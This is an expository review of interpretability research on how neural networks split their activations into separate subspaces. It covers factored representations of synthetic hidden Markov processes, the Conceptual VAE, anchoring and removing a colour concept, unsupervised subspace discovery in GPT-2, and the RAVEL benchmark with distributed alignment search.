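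Most of the processes are hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states. The current state determines the probability of each token. Predicting the next token as well as possible requires using the earlier tokens to work out the probability of each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call the list of these probabilities the predictive vector. Earlier work found that the activations of transformers trained on a single process form the same pattern as these vectors.

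With several processes there are two natural ways to store the information. A joint representation has one probability for every combination of hidden states. Two processes with three states each have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The nine probabilities must add up to 1, so only eight can vary freely, and the representation needs 8 dimensions. A factored representation stores the probabilities for each process separately, in its own subspace at right angles to the others. Three probabilities that add up to 1 need two dimensions, so two processes need 2 + 2 = 4. In general, if process n has $d_n$ states, the two representations need

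$$\prod_n d_n-1\quad\text{(joint)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n (d_n-1)\quad\text{(factored)}$$

dimensions. With five three-state processes the numbers are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10.

The factored representation is smaller because it leaves out any correlation between the processes. It loses no information if the processes are uncorrelated. Suppose two processes each have two states, A and B, and all four combinations are equally probable at first. A token then arrives that favours A over B by 4 to 1 for each process, so the probability of A rises to 0.8 for both. The joint probabilities are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that both are in A, 0.16 for each mixed pair and 0.04 that both are in B. The two separate probabilities are therefore enough to calculate all four joint ones.

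Shai and colleagues show that this continues to hold as more tokens arrive if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once one knows the token, each process's probabilities can be updated without reference to the others. In their notation η is a predictive vector, and the matrix T for a token contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting that token. The symbol ⊗ stands for forming all products of the entries. Conditional independence means that the matrix for the whole system is itself such a product, so that

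$$(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)\,(T_1\otimes T_2)=(\eta_1T_1)\otimes(\eta_2T_2).$$

Rescaling after each token makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the probabilities start as a product, they remain a product. The condition even allows one process to influence another. The second process can behave differently depending on the first one's latest sub-token, because the merged token identifies that sub-token and the two updates can still proceed separately.

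Random noise breaks the condition. If half of all tokens in the example above are replaced by random ones, with no way to tell which, each joint probability moves halfway to 0.25. This gives 0.445 for A and A, 0.205 for each mixed pair and 0.145 for B and B. Each process on its own is in state A with probability 0.65, so if the two were independent, both would be in state A with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 rather than 0.445. They are dependent because finding the first process in state B would make it more likely that the token was noise, and hence that the second process is in state B too. A factored representation cannot capture this dependence, so its predictions are slightly worse.

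### The experiment with five processes

The main experiment used five processes. Three were copies of Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. The other two were copies of Bloch Walk, which has four symbols. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce Bloch Walk, but a single quantum bit of memory is enough to simulate it. Like Mess3's, its predictive vector varies in two dimensions, so the counts of 242 and 10 still apply.

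The sub-tokens can combine in 3³ × 4² = 432 ways. With a marker for the start of a sequence, the vocabulary has 433 tokens. One way to number them is

$$x=z_1+3z_2+9z_3+27z_4+108z_5,$$

where $z_1$ to $z_5$ are the sub-tokens. The combination (2, 0, 1, 3, 1) then becomes token 200. Nothing about the number 200 tells the network that it has five parts.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. They compared its activations after the last layer with the exact predictive vectors, which they could calculate because they had designed the processes that generated the data.

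A linear regression, used here like a linear probe, accurately recovered the predictive vectors of all five processes. This doesn't show whether the network represents the processes separately or jointly. The probabilities for a single process are sums of joint probabilities, so the regression would also succeed on a joint representation.

The number of dimensions is more informative. Shai and colleagues counted how many principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance. A factored representation should need 10, and a joint one should need 135, because the other 107 of its 242 dimensions vary little. The untrained network needed about 100, and the trained network needed 11.

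To test whether the subspaces were separate, the researchers generated sequences for each of the five processes in which only that process's sub-tokens varied. The directions in which the activations changed define that process's subspace. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but the pooled activations needed only 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions, so the subspaces are nearly but not completely separate.

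Matching counts don't establish right angles, however, since two lines at 45 degrees also span a two-dimensional plane. Shai and colleagues therefore measured the angles as well. Their overlap score for two subspaces is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two. The score is 0 for orthogonal subspaces, 1 if one contains the other, and 0.5 for two lines at 45 degrees. During training it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two principal components of each. Those two components are the ones that should carry the predictive vector.

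The separation began before the first layer, in the table of vectors that the network assigns to its tokens. This table had about 12 important dimensions, which is the number needed to store the five sub-tokens separately, so the network had in effect split token 200 into its five parts. A sub-token with three possible symbols needs two dimensions and one with four needs three, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12.

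Shai and colleagues also trained networks with residual streams of 480 dimensions, which have room for a joint representation with 242, and these networks still used the factored form. This suggests that lack of space was not the only reason the networks with 120 dimensions used it. Longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

In the second regime, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on what came before it. The states of different processes were now correlated overall but still conditionally independent. The network again needed about 10 dimensions, as the theory predicts.

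### Data that do not factor

In the third regime, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, at rates from 0.1 to 50 per cent. The factored representation then loses information, so a network that only minimized its prediction error would eventually have to use more dimensions.

At every noise level, the network's activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At noise rates up to 5 per cent, they stayed close to the result for clean data. From 10 per cent upwards, they gradually spread into more dimensions as training continued. Even at the highest rates, the final activations looked more like a factored representation than a joint one.

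Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for organizing their activations into low-dimensional orthogonal subspaces, even when a larger representation would predict better. They call this the factored world hypothesis. The order of events during training supports it, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Learning what each process will do next probably reduces the error much faster than learning the correlations that noise introduces, so any network that first learns whatever reduces the error fastest would look factored early in training. The final state at high noise is also hard to interpret, because the noisy runs in the main text used the 120-dimensional network, which was too small to hold the full joint representation.

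The preference for factored representations does not seem specific to transformers, though it may be weaker in other networks. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time, needed 10 dimensions when it was 32 neurons wide and 16 when it was 64 wide. Even with 256 neurons, enough for the joint representation, its representation was closer to the factored one. LSTMs, a more complex kind of recurrent network, used more dimensions than simple recurrent networks of the same width.

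### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

The transformer separated the processes without labels. This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues that separation without labels requires a bias in both the data and the model. The data had such a bias because the program built them from processes that update separately. Locatello and colleagues suggest order in time as a source of information that a set of separate images lacks.

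The network's bias may come partly from the softmax at its output. If the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its sub-tokens, so its log probability is a sum with one term for each process. A softmax network computes log probabilities, up to a constant, as a linear function of its last activation, so it can easily produce the right answer by adding contributions from separate subspaces. This would not explain why the subspaces are at right angles, because subspaces at 60 degrees could produce the same sums.

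The separation is also less specific than the one the theorem rules out. The network represents each process in its own plane, but the experiment does not identify preferred axes within that plane. In terms of conceptual spaces, the network recovers something like the domains, but the quality dimensions within them remain undetermined.

Finally, to find the planes, the researchers had to vary one process at a time, which requires knowing which sub-tokens each token contains. Shai and colleagues say that new tools will be needed to find such subspaces without this knowledge, which is not available for real language models.

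### What synthetic data can show

Synthetic data make claims of separation falsifiable. The theory gave predictions of 10 and 135 dimensions before anyone examined the network, and the measured value of 11 is consistent only with the first. Studies of feathers and flying in language models have no prediction this exact to test.

The data differ from text in ways that probably favour the result. Every combination of sub-tokens has its own token, whereas a language has no separate word for every combination of size, colour and continent. Attributes in text are also correlated, as feathers and egg-laying are, and they are seldom independent even given the preceding words.

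The number of factors also matters. Five processes need only 10 of the network's 120 dimensions, so there is plenty of room to keep them at right angles. A language model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions. All five processes are also active at every step, whereas much of what a language model knows, such as facts about penguins, is rarely relevant. In the toy models of superposition, networks let rarely active features overlap. Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under even more pressure to factor because a joint representation of the world would be impossibly large. That is a good reason to expect some form of compression, but it could be superposition.

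The experiments also measure activations without changing them. Shai and colleagues take the early separation in the token vectors as a sign that later layers use the subspaces. Intervening on one process's plane and checking that only the predictions for that process change would test this directly.

### The Conceptual VAE

A more direct way to obtain known dimensions is to assign them during training. Clark and colleagues had only assumed that a network could supply separable dimensions. Clark and three co-workers later built a network that has them by design, described in *The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022). They trained it on 3,000 simple pictures of coloured shapes, each with four labels, such as "blue, small, circle, top".

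An ordinary VAE pulls the numbers for all images towards one round Gaussian, which, as in the example of the circles, looks the same from every angle. The Conceptual VAE reserves one axis each for colour, size, shape and position, and gives every label its own Gaussian on the relevant axis. "Red", for instance, is a mean and a variance on the colour axis. Training adjusts these along with the rest of the network. For every picture it penalizes the reconstruction error and the distance between the encoder's output and the Gaussians of the picture's labels. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two Gaussians on one axis is

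$$D=\log\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_x}+\frac{\sigma_x^2+(\mu_x-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac12,$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation for the picture, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ those for the concept.

After training, the means on the colour axis were −0.77 for blue, −0.08 for green and 0.83 for red. The network classifies a new picture by finding the nearest concept on each axis. Suppose the encoder gives a picture a colour mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.02. With the published variances (about 0.028 for red and 0.013 for green), the divergence is about 1.0 from red and 17.3 from green, so the network labels the picture red. On 300 test pictures, this method was right every time for colour and shape, 99 per cent of the time for size and 97 per cent for position.

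Researchers can also change one property at a time by altering its axis. When Shaikh and colleagues encoded a large red circle, altered only the number for colour and decoded the result, they obtained the same circle in other colours. Altering the number for shape produced intermediate forms, such as something between a circle and a square. The separation was not perfect, as one of two spare axes carried some information about size.

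The labels are names without any order, but the network placed "medium" between "small" and "large". In a second experiment with seven colours, it arranged them as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green. This is the order of the rainbow with the circle of hues cut between green and blue. Other runs began and ended with different colours. A straight axis has to cut the circle somewhere, so two neighbouring hues end up at opposite ends.

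Fewer labels per picture were enough if there were more pictures. With 12,000 pictures and only one label on each, accuracy was still 100 per cent for colour and shape, 95 per cent for size and 92 per cent for position.

Shaikh and colleagues connect the model to Gärdenfors's theory by treating each Gaussian as a fuzzy concept, which applies to a point to some degree between 0 and 1. The points where a concept applies to at least a given degree form an unbroken interval, which is a convex set. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) later described the whole space as a product of one-dimensional domains. That is simpler than the theory requires. The pictures varied in saturation and brightness as well as hue, but the colour axis represents only the named hues. The results show that a network can work well with one axis per named domain, but they give no evidence that a network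 would develop such axes on its own, because the training procedure assigned them.

### Anchoring a single colour

The Conceptual VAE requires a named axis for every domain of interest. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use very few labels to fix the positions of only one or two concepts and let the network arrange the rest. They want to know in advance where a network will store a concept so that they can suppress or delete it later.

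The project's test case is a tiny autoencoder for colours. It takes the red, green and blue values of a colour, encodes them as an activation with four or five dimensions, scales the activation to length 1 and reconstructs the colour. An earlier post, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, explains that colours have exact numerical values, so anyone can check the result of an intervention, and a structure that people can see at a glance.

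During training, an anchoring penalty pulls examples labelled "red" towards the first axis. For a labelled example with activation z, the penalty is 1 − z · v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0). It is zero when the activation points exactly along the axis. Another penalty pushes all activations apart. In some experiments, a second label marks vivid colours and pulls those examples towards the plane of the first two axes.

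The labels were deliberately unreliable. A colour with red, green and blue values r, g and b received the label "red" with probability

$$0.08\,\left[r\left(1-\tfrac g2-\tfrac b2\right)\right]^8.$$

Pure red was therefore labelled only 8 per cent of the time, and an orange with values (1, 0.5, 0) only 0.8 per cent. A training run drew 96,064 examples, of which 83 on average (about 0.09 per cent) carried the label. The labels were less scarce than that percentage suggests, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours.

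These labels were enough to put red where Fraser and Wielopolski wanted it. With the labels for vivid colours, the hues formed a colour wheel in the chosen plane, although only red had a fixed position on it. In terms of the impossibility theorem, the labels supply the missing information for one axis. In the two-dimensional example with circles, fixing the size direction would also fix the brightness direction, apart from its sign. In four dimensions, however, the other three axes can still rotate freely.

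### Removing red

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the red axis, and it can be switched off again. Their full formula applies suppression only to activations that point towards red. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero all the weights that lead into or out of the red axis.

They measured the damage as the mean squared error of the reconstructed colour. If the network outputs medium grey in place of pure red, the error is 0.25. If it outputs a random colour, the expected error is one third. The table shows how much each intervention increased the error, which was zero beforehand.

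| Colour | Anchored network, suppression | Anchored network, ablation | Isolated network, suppression | Isolated network, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppression removed red and left the other colours intact, but ablation in the anchored network also destroyed cyan. The network had stored cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis, so deleting the axis removed both colours. Even a direction that the experimenters chose for red may therefore carry other colours.

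The isolated network avoids this. It has a fifth dimension, and early in training an additional penalty pushes every colour away from the red axis. The anchoring penalty then brings red back. Cyan ends up elsewhere, so deleting the axis removes only red.

The results in the table come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. Fraser and Wielopolski scored each run by how closely the damage to a colour followed its similarity to red, where 1 is a perfect fit. Suppression was reliable, scoring 0.95 ± 0.02 across runs. Ablation scored 0.86 ± 0.15, so some runs were much less selective than the published one. The method also needed hand-tuned schedules that changed the strength of each penalty during training, because no fixed setting worked well.

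Both publications are cautious about language models. Colours have a simple geometry of their own, which may be why a single anchor organizes them so well, and examples of deception are much harder to label than examples of red. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages of text and applying a weak penalty to every token in them, but they have not tried this. They also warn that deletion may leave traces. If it removes an input's main component, the activation could be unusually short before the network rescales it, which might reveal to an attacker what the developers had removed.

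## Finding subspaces without labels

Shai and colleagues varied one hidden process at a time in their synthetic data, but nobody can do this with ordinary text. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) propose neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which needs only a network's activations. NDM divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces, and people then work out what each one contains.

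### Earlier methods for image classifiers

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022), a paper on vision models, defined a concept as a low-dimensional subspace of a hidden layer rather than a single direction, because examples of one concept can differ in several ways. Its method writes each activation as a weighted sum of a few others. Activations in the same subspace tend to appear in one another's sums, so the method uses the sums to cluster the activations, then finds the main directions of each cluster. In VGG16, an older image classifier, the clusters for basketball pictures corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or wall of the gym. Single directions from principal component analysis missed the ball.

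Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, used a method closer in form to NDM. They rotate the activation space with an orthogonal matrix and divide the new coordinates into blocks, one per concept. They train the rotation so that the blocks contribute as much as possible to a particular output. For "basketball" in VGG16, four blocks picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Training on one output limits the search to what the classifier uses, but someone has to choose that output first. NDM also rotates and divides the space, but it uses only the distribution of the activations.

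### Features that exclude each other

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks stored sparse features on overlapping directions. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for this overlap than sparsity. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. Because such features never occur together, a network can store them on overlapping directions with little interference.

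Overlapping features interfere with each other when they occur together. Suppose five features point in directions evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The sum of the first and third points exactly along the second, so the second appears active when it isn't. It therefore helps a network to pack mutually exclusive features into one subspace and to put features that often co-occur at right angles. Ideally, the features fall into independent groups with at most one active feature in each, and each group has its own subspace. The factored account of Shai and colleagues likewise predicts one orthogonal subspace per independent factor, and Huang and Hahn compare their groups to what other researchers call irreducible multi-dimensional features.

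They tested the premise on a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature 75 per cent of the time and none otherwise. After training, the reconstruction missed only 5.9 per cent of the variance. Features overlapped within each group but were orthogonal across groups. Each group took up five dimensions.

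Two variations support the explanation. When each group was inactive 75 per cent of the time, features from different groups were seldom active together, and their directions began to overlap. Another network had four groups but only 10 dimensions, too few for four orthogonal subspaces, so the two groups with the rarer features shared one.

### Learning where to cut

NDM searches for such subspaces in the following steps:

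1. Multiply every activation h by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
2. Cut the new coordinates into equal blocks. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so Huang and Hahn began with 24 blocks of 32.
3. Within each block, find the nearest neighbour of every activation in a large sample.
4. Adjust R to bring these neighbours closer together.
5. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by their combined number of dimensions, and merge pairs that exceed a threshold.
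6. Continue until no pair exceeds the threshold.

If $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation n that lies in block s, and n* is its nearest neighbour there, step 4 minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\left\|\hat h_n^{(s)}-\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right\|\qquad\text{subject to } R^{\top}R=I.$$

Huang and Hahn use a three-dimensional example to explain why this should work. Three mutually exclusive features point in different directions in the xy plane, and two others lie along the z axis. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. With the correct split, into xy and z, the projections onto the xy plane fall on three lines. With a split into xz and y, the projections fill the xz plane, because any strength of a feature in the first group can occur with any strength of one in the second.

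Points on a few lines have much closer neighbours than points spread over an area. For instance, 10,000 points spaced evenly along three lines of length 1 are about 0.0003 apart, while the same number spread evenly over a unit square are 0.01 apart. The wrong cut therefore produces a much larger loss.

The method also has a statistical justification that doesn't require strict mutual exclusion. Total correlation measures how far several variables depend on one another:

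$$C(X_1,\dots,X_S)=\sum_s H(X_s)-H(X_1,\dots,X_S),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable is. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged. Moving neighbours closer together lowers the entropy of the individual blocks, so it also lowers their total correlation. Huang and Hahn call this argument heuristic, since the usual estimate of entropy uses the logarithm of the distance and their loss uses the distance itself.

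In the toy network with two groups, NDM started with six blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six, each depending almost entirely on one group. It was less exact with 400 features in four groups, where it returned five blocks. The rotation sometimes settles on a solution that small adjustments can't improve, although a better one exists.

### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI in which earlier researchers had traced two circuits. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a task. One circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The earlier work shows which information passes through which layer, and Huang and Hahn checked whether NDM had put that information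 in a single subspace.

For the year, they ran the model on the original sentence and on one in which the war began in 1701. They then copied the coordinates of one subspace from the second run into the first, let the model finish, and measured how much less probability it gave to years after 1732. This kind of intervention is known as patching. They repeated it for every subspace and summarized the effects Δ with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality:

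$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|\Delta_i-\Delta_j|}{2S\sum_i\Delta_i},$$

where S is the number of subspaces. If four subspaces have effects of 9, 1, 0 and 0, the coefficient is 56/80 = 0.7. It would be 0 if all the effects were equal and 0.75, the maximum for four subspaces, if only one had any effect. Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

A large subspace could score well because it contains most of the information of every kind, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The table gives the three coefficients in that order. The strongest baseline built subspaces from clusters of similar directions in a sparse autoencoder.

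| Information | Layer | NDM | Clustered autoencoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Whether John or Mary comes first | 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Whether John or Mary comes first | 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| The name John | 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

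NDM averaged 0.71, the clustered directions 0.56, two versions of principal component analysis 0.38 and 0.32, and a random rotation 0.21. NDM scored lower than the clustered directions on three of the 15 measures, all in layer 8. In the year test, patching one of the 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

The average of 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the settings that did best on these same tests. But 22 of the 24 combinations they tried scored above 0.56, the baseline's best result across several settings, so the advantage over the baselines doesn't depend on a lucky choice. Patching a subspace can also produce misleading effects, though Huang and Hahn argue that the low mutual information between their subspaces makes this unlikely.

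### Reading the subspaces

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn take the part of one activation that lies in it and search about 1.2 million other activations for similar ones. They then read the texts that produced the matches and look for common features. For the word "a" in a passage about a software licence, four subspaces of layer 4 each encoded a different type of information: the current token ("a"), the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (around the 118th token), and the topic (licences and permission). Each subspace carried the same type of information for other words too.

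The layer's other subspaces separate information less cleanly. Five of its 11 subspaces encode slightly different versions of the last few tokens and together take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Another indicates whether an uncommon token has occurred before, but encodes the current token when it hasn't. Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for two subspaces in layer 4 and four of the 13 in layer 9. Subspaces that are hard to interpret can still matter. In layer 8, the subspace that most affected whether the model treated John or Mary as the first name has nearly all its activations pointing in a similar direction, as does one of the unexplained subspaces in layer 4.

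The circuit tests can also suggest too narrow a label for a subspace. The starting year was concentrated in one subspace of layer 9, but in other texts that subspace held different things, such as the word fragment "ant". It seems to store whatever the model is about to copy from an earlier, similar passage.

Like the domains of a conceptual space, each of these subspaces groups values of one general kind. However, most of them concern the text itself rather than qualities of the things it describes. None of the labels in layer 4 or layer 9 corresponds to size, sweetness or colour.

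### Variables and their values

Huang and Hahn compare a subspace to a variable in a computer program, and the features inside it to the values the variable can take. If the variable is "previous token", its values include "John" and "Mary". A sparse autoencoder may have a separate feature for each value, but it doesn't record that the features belong together or that they exclude each other.

Suppose an experimenter wants to change the previous token represented in an activation from John to Mary. Turning on an autoencoder's Mary feature leaves the John feature on, so the activation represents both. Turning off only the John feature leaves no previous token represented. Replacing the activation's component in the previous-token subspace swaps John for Mary. Subspaces are also easier to interpret, since someone who has examined a few values in a subspace can usually guess what the others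 represent.

Huang and Hahn hope to build circuits out of such variables, but haven't yet done so. The weights of an attention head would show which subspaces it reads from and writes to, and the resulting circuit diagram would apply to every input.

### Knowledge from the text and from the weights

The larger models in the study are Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Researchers know their circuits in less detail, so Huang and Hahn designed prompts that should activate two mechanisms. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ask which prize he won. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from knowledge stored in its weights.

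Huang and Hahn made two altered versions of each prompt. In one, an invented name replaces Planck's throughout, so the model has no stored knowledge to use. In the other, the invented name replaces only the first mention, so the false statement is no longer about Planck. Over 552 prompts, Qwen originally gave the answer from the text about 60 per cent of the time. When they patched one 256-dimensional subspace using the first altered version, this rose to 100 per cent. When they patched the same subspace using the second version, the rate of stored answers didn't change. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the text. Some of Gemma's subspaces also affected only one mechanism, whereas the subspaces from the baselines typically affected both.

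This is good evidence that the network uses the two subspaces differently, but it doesn't establish that one contains stored facts and the other facts from the text. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace could affect the answer by carrying supporting information, such as the fact that a name is repeated. They found that the large Qwen subspace encoded a first name alone only as part of a person's name, but encoded the person's profession once the tokens identified a known economist.

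They didn't look for separate subspaces for attributes such as a city's continent and country. A city's country usually determines its continent, so they doubt that the model would represent the two separately, and NDM might merge them even if it did. The same would presumably apply to feathers and egg-laying. NDM looks for statistical independence, but many attributes that people distinguish are far from independent.

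### How much depends on the settings

The number of subspaces depends partly on the merging threshold, which the experimenter chooses. In one series of short training runs on layer 9 of GPT-2, raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number from 5 to 19. Longer training with a larger sample narrowed the range to between 9 and 15, and the average Gini coefficient stayed between 0.65 and 0.71. So the method finds useful divisions at several thresholds, but it doesn't determine how many variables GPT-2 has. The best average Gini coefficient also fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when the text came from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data.

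The method can't find subspaces smaller than the initial block size, which was 32 dimensions for GPT-2. A variable with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, might need only a few dimensions. Huang and Hahn also tried splitting large subspaces instead of merging small ones, which would give a hierarchy of variables, but preliminary results were no better.

A more basic limitation is that the method forces the subspaces to be orthogonal. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 24 orthogonal subspaces of 32 dimensions each, and a language model surely represents more than 24 things. When the toy network with four groups ran out of space in its 10 dimensions, the groups overlapped, and no set of orthogonal subspaces can separate overlapping groups. Such overlap may be one reason some of the subspaces in GPT-2 are mixed or hard to interpret.

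### Subspaces that overlap or change from place to place

Later work relaxes the requirement of one fixed orthogonal division. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) keeps the structure of a sparse autoencoder but gives each unit a small subspace instead of a single direction. The method's theory assumes that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, which allows many more of them than if they had to be exactly orthogonal.

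They also prove that ordinary autoencoders have to break up features with several dimensions. If a feature has d dimensions and at most k < d directions can be active at once, an autoencoder that reconstructs activations of length t to within an error of ε needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions for it, where C is a constant. With two dimensions and one active direction, halving the error doubles this minimum. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, their method reduced feature absorption, the problem that Zhang and colleagues observed with words beginning with "s". In GPT-2, this came at the cost of less accurate reconstruction.

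Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, let the subspaces differ from one part of the activation space to another. Their model describes an activation x as

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region k, the columns of $W_k$ span that region's own subspace, and z gives the position within it. They fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with a 10-dimensional subspace, to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, again without labels. One region in Llama contained uses of the word "National". Within it, one direction promoted words such as "League" and "Football", and another promoted "Commission" and "Congress". A broader topic, such as emotions, usually covered several neighbouring regions.

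The method separates two ways of representing a concept that NDM treats alike. In Gemma, Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could change the continent the model assigned to a city, using labels to select the relevant parts of the decomposition. Using only the centres, they scored 86 per cent, as well as they did with the centres and local directions together. On a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the local directions lowered the score from 80 to 39 per cent. The continent therefore seems to depend on which region an activation is in, while the position of the answer depends largely on where the activation lies within a region. Shafran and colleagues compared their method with sparse autoencoders and several supervised methods on these tasks, but not with NDM.

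## Testing whether a subspace carries one attribute and no other

If an experimenter replaces everything a language model has stored about Paris with what it has stored about Tokyo, the model will probably answer that Paris is in Asia and that people there speak Japanese. Evidence that a subspace carries only the continent must therefore show that changing the subspace changes the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about the language, the latitude and other attributes of Paris.

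### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that tests both whether a subspace carries a given attribute and whether it carries any others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They tested Llama2-7B on the 800 cities and 90 prompt wordings it handled best, and it answered 97.1 per cent of these questions correctly before any intervention.

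To test a subspace for country, the researchers run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. They then run the model on a question about Paris and replace Paris's part with Tokyo's. For cities, they do this in the residual stream of layer 16, at the last token of the city's name. The answers in the fourth column of the table below are invented.

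| Attribute | Paris | Tokyo | Answer about Paris after the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan | changed, as intended |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia | should have stayed |
| Language | French | Japanese | French | stayed |
| Latitude | 49 | 36 | 49 | stayed |
| Longitude | 2 | 140 | 2 | stayed |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo | Asia/Tokyo | should have stayed |

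The cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute to which the model now gives Tokyo's answer, here 1. The isolation score is the share of the other answers that stay correct for Paris, here 3/5 = 0.6. For an attribute A among n attributes, the benchmark averages the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac12\Big[\text{Cause}(A)+\text{Iso}(A)\Big],\qquad \text{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\ne A}\Pr(\text{answer about }B\text{ stays}).$$

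The example scores 0.8. An average like this can be misleading, because a patch that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score near 1, so it scores almost 0.5.

### Distributed alignment search

The most successful methods on RAVEL learn a subspace from the effects of patching it. Geiger and colleagues introduced the basic version, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works as follows:

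1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Start with k directions at right angles, written as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Patch the activation for Paris with the part of Tokyo's that lies in the subspace:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{Paris}}+VV^{\top}(h_{\text{Tokyo}}-h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

3. Let the model finish, and see how much probability it gives to "Japan".
4. Adjust V to raise that probability, leaving the model's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs of cities.

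Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the size of the subspace.

A subspace that matches an attribute perfectly can still have further structure. In one of the original experiments, DAS found a subspace that perfectly matched the relation of entailment between words, but Geiger and colleagues could break it down into parts that encoded the identity of the words.

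DAS also rewards only the intended change, so it can select a subspace that encodes much other information about a city. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty whenever the patch changes the answer about another attribute.

### How the methods compare

The table gives the scores, in per cent, for entities that were not in the training data. The last column is the average disentanglement score across all five kinds of entity.

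| Method | What it patches | Isolation, cities | Cause, cities | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | directions of greatest variation, picked by a classifier | 35.2 | 42.2 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned directions, picked by a classifier | 81.9 | 23.7 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | the subspace whose removal most hinders a linear probe | 51.6 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
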